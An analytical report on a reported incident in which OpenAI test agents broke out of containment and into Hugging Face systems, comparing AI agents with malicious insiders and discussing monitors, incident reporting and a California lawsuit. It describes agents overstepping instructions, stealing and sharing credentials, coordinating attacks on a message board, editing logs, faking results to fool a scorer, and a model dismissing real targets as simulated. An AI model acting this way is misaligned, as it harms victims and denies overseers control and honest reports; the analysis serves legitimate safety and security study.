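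Moussouris concludes that the model was "doing exactly what it was told", but the transcripts published five weeks later contradict this. Each agent was told to use one particular flaw and that it would fail if it used another route. The agents often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and then carried on, so Moussouris's description would better suit an ordinary program with a bug.

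An alignment researcher wants to know why the agents carried on. OpenAI searched its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on.

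The test itself also pushed them. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Compared with the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there. Agents with larger budgets for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI's alignment repairs therefore include penalising such behaviour throughout training, adding examples about unauthorised access, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

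OpenAI had already tried containment without the alignment repairs. On 5 July, before the attack, its staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt the service, closed the hole and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw. The fix addressed the weakness staff had found, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a trained habit of looking for ways round them. Total isolation might have held, but it isn't an option for customers whose agents have to read email.

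Retraining alone would leave too much risk. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In a later simulation of part of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. That is real progress, but not enough for a security team to rely on. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

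Outsiders can't yet check either explanation of the OpenAI case very well. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. The investigators could not query the research model, and OpenAI could redact their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without an explanation. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigation was not independent, and one proposed compulsory investigations after serious incidents. The objection is fair about the investigation's scope, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it much more data each time.

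### How far the insider comparison holds

Staff who work on insider risk look for motives such as debt, resentment or an approach from a foreign state. The OpenAI agents had no such history and were trying to pass a test set by their own developer, though the AI labels also attributed a wish to help other agents to 21 of the 100. Investigators can read a model's written account of its decisions, which a human thief rarely leaves, but the account may mislead them. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make this less plausible, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the proof that they were real was unambiguous, so the stated belief was probably more of an excuse than a reason.

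An agent is harder to identify than an employee. An employee has a name and usually an account, so an investigator can connect a stolen file to a person. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal service, and removed it from new work only after the July takeover. The agents later had trouble with impersonation among themselves, and at least 19 of them published keys for signing messages. A company can fix much of this by giving every run its own credentials, but it still has to decide whether the culprit is one run, the model behind it or the whole family of models, since disabling a single run leaves thousands of others with the same tendencies.

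Deterrence mostly fails against agents. A clerk may leave the salary records alone for fear of prison, but an agent's run will end anyway. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model, which protects people from that model but is unlikely to deter the next one. The one threat the agents did respond to was the check they expected from the scorer, which led them to research ways of falsifying their records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results. The fakes investigators found were small trials, and the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

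Testing a model before release is the equivalent of a background check. Anthropic's tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. But a developer can learn more about a model in one respect than an employer can about an applicant, because it can return the model to the moment of a decision, change one fact and run it again hundreds of times. Anthropic did this with its internal research model, which had stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. The model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop had been partly luck.

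The comparison between a model and a malicious insider is weakest when many copies of the model act alike. Insider programmes rely on most employees being honest and on some being willing to report a colleague. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, but a single agent that finds a password can post it for all the others.

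### Which insider measures carry over

| Measure | Use with employees | Use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | People get only the access their job needs | Carries over, and can be stricter, with access that expires when the task ends |
| Logging | A record shows who did what | Carries over if agents cannot alter the record and somebody acts on it |
| Separation of duties | A risky step needs two people | Carries over if the second party is a person or a very different system |
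| Background checks | Past conduct helps to predict future conduct | Carries over in part, through tests and reruns |
| Discipline | Fear of dismissal discourages theft | Does not carry over |
| Reports from colleagues | Honest staff raise the alarm | Unreliable among copies of one model |

Logs are useful only if somebody understands them in time. Agents edited the records they could reach, but investigators had a separate set that those edits didn't affect. Reading it took six days on site and about $400,000 worth of AI processing, so a company can't wait until after an incident to start this work. OpenAI now runs monitors that read agents' reasoning as they work, and says these would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible but made in hindsight, and Anthropic found that similar monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the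 model's talk of a simulation misled them too.

Separation of duties has the same difficulty, because a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and two copies of one model may well do so. The METR and Redwood team saw a hint of this when it used GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts. One analysis played down an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code, and a second AI review described that analysis as possibly too harsh.

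Copies of a model sometimes restrain each other. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account, and another vetoed the plan as social engineering. But the agent that objected had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so its veto is poor evidence that it would have stopped the attack. A person's approval or a fixed rule in ordinary software is a better second check on a payment or a deletion than another copy.

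### Recording an attack without an attacker

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is developing a common form for reporting AI incidents. Its paper *When it comes to AI incidents* explains why security teams may not adopt the form as it stands. To judge whether publishing the details of an incident would help defenders more than attackers, these teams need to know how easily an attacker could repeat the harm, how widely the method is known and which other products share the weak component.

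Adding those questions to every report would cause a different problem. If a camera fails to recognise some people as human because of their features, the report should describe who was harmed and how. If burglars learn to alter their faces so that the same camera ignores them, the report also needs to cover how hard the trick is and who knows it. The OECD article proposes either adding fields for security incidents only or handling them in a separate process, with a clear way to move cases between the two.

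Its examples separate accidents from attacks that somebody intended. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither category, because it involved stolen credentials and days of deliberate intrusion, but no person intended it. Hugging Face sensibly treated it as a crime and told the police before anyone knew who was responsible. For OpenAI it was also a training failure, and OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories.

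A useful record of the event would include the security fields and others that alignment researchers need, such as the model version, the instructions, which safeguards were off, how many agents ran and how many joined the attack. Readers need the total to interpret the number that joined, because 700 out of 800 agents is a much larger share than 700 out of 50,000.

The form also has to allow for later revisions. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer study it called them misalignment, because the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The fourth incident happened in January but was not found until August, because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A count of incidents therefore depends partly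 on how thoroughly each company searches.

### Legal duties and the California suit

Late discovery can also delay reports required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' faked records might fit, but a lawyer could argue that the agents faked them in small trials to fool a scorer.

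The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it also defines those incidents mainly in terms of serious harm. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR apply if an intruder reaches personal data, but the main duty to notify falls on the organisation that held the data, which here would be the victim. The California report goes to the state. Moussouris's proposal would fill a gap by making the developer tell the victim directly.

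California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's own report, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but that this is clearer in hindsight. A security expert could tell the court what a competent team should have done about the alert. The court would also need an alignment researcher to explain what OpenAI's training had rewarded, because whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to attack another company partly depends on that.
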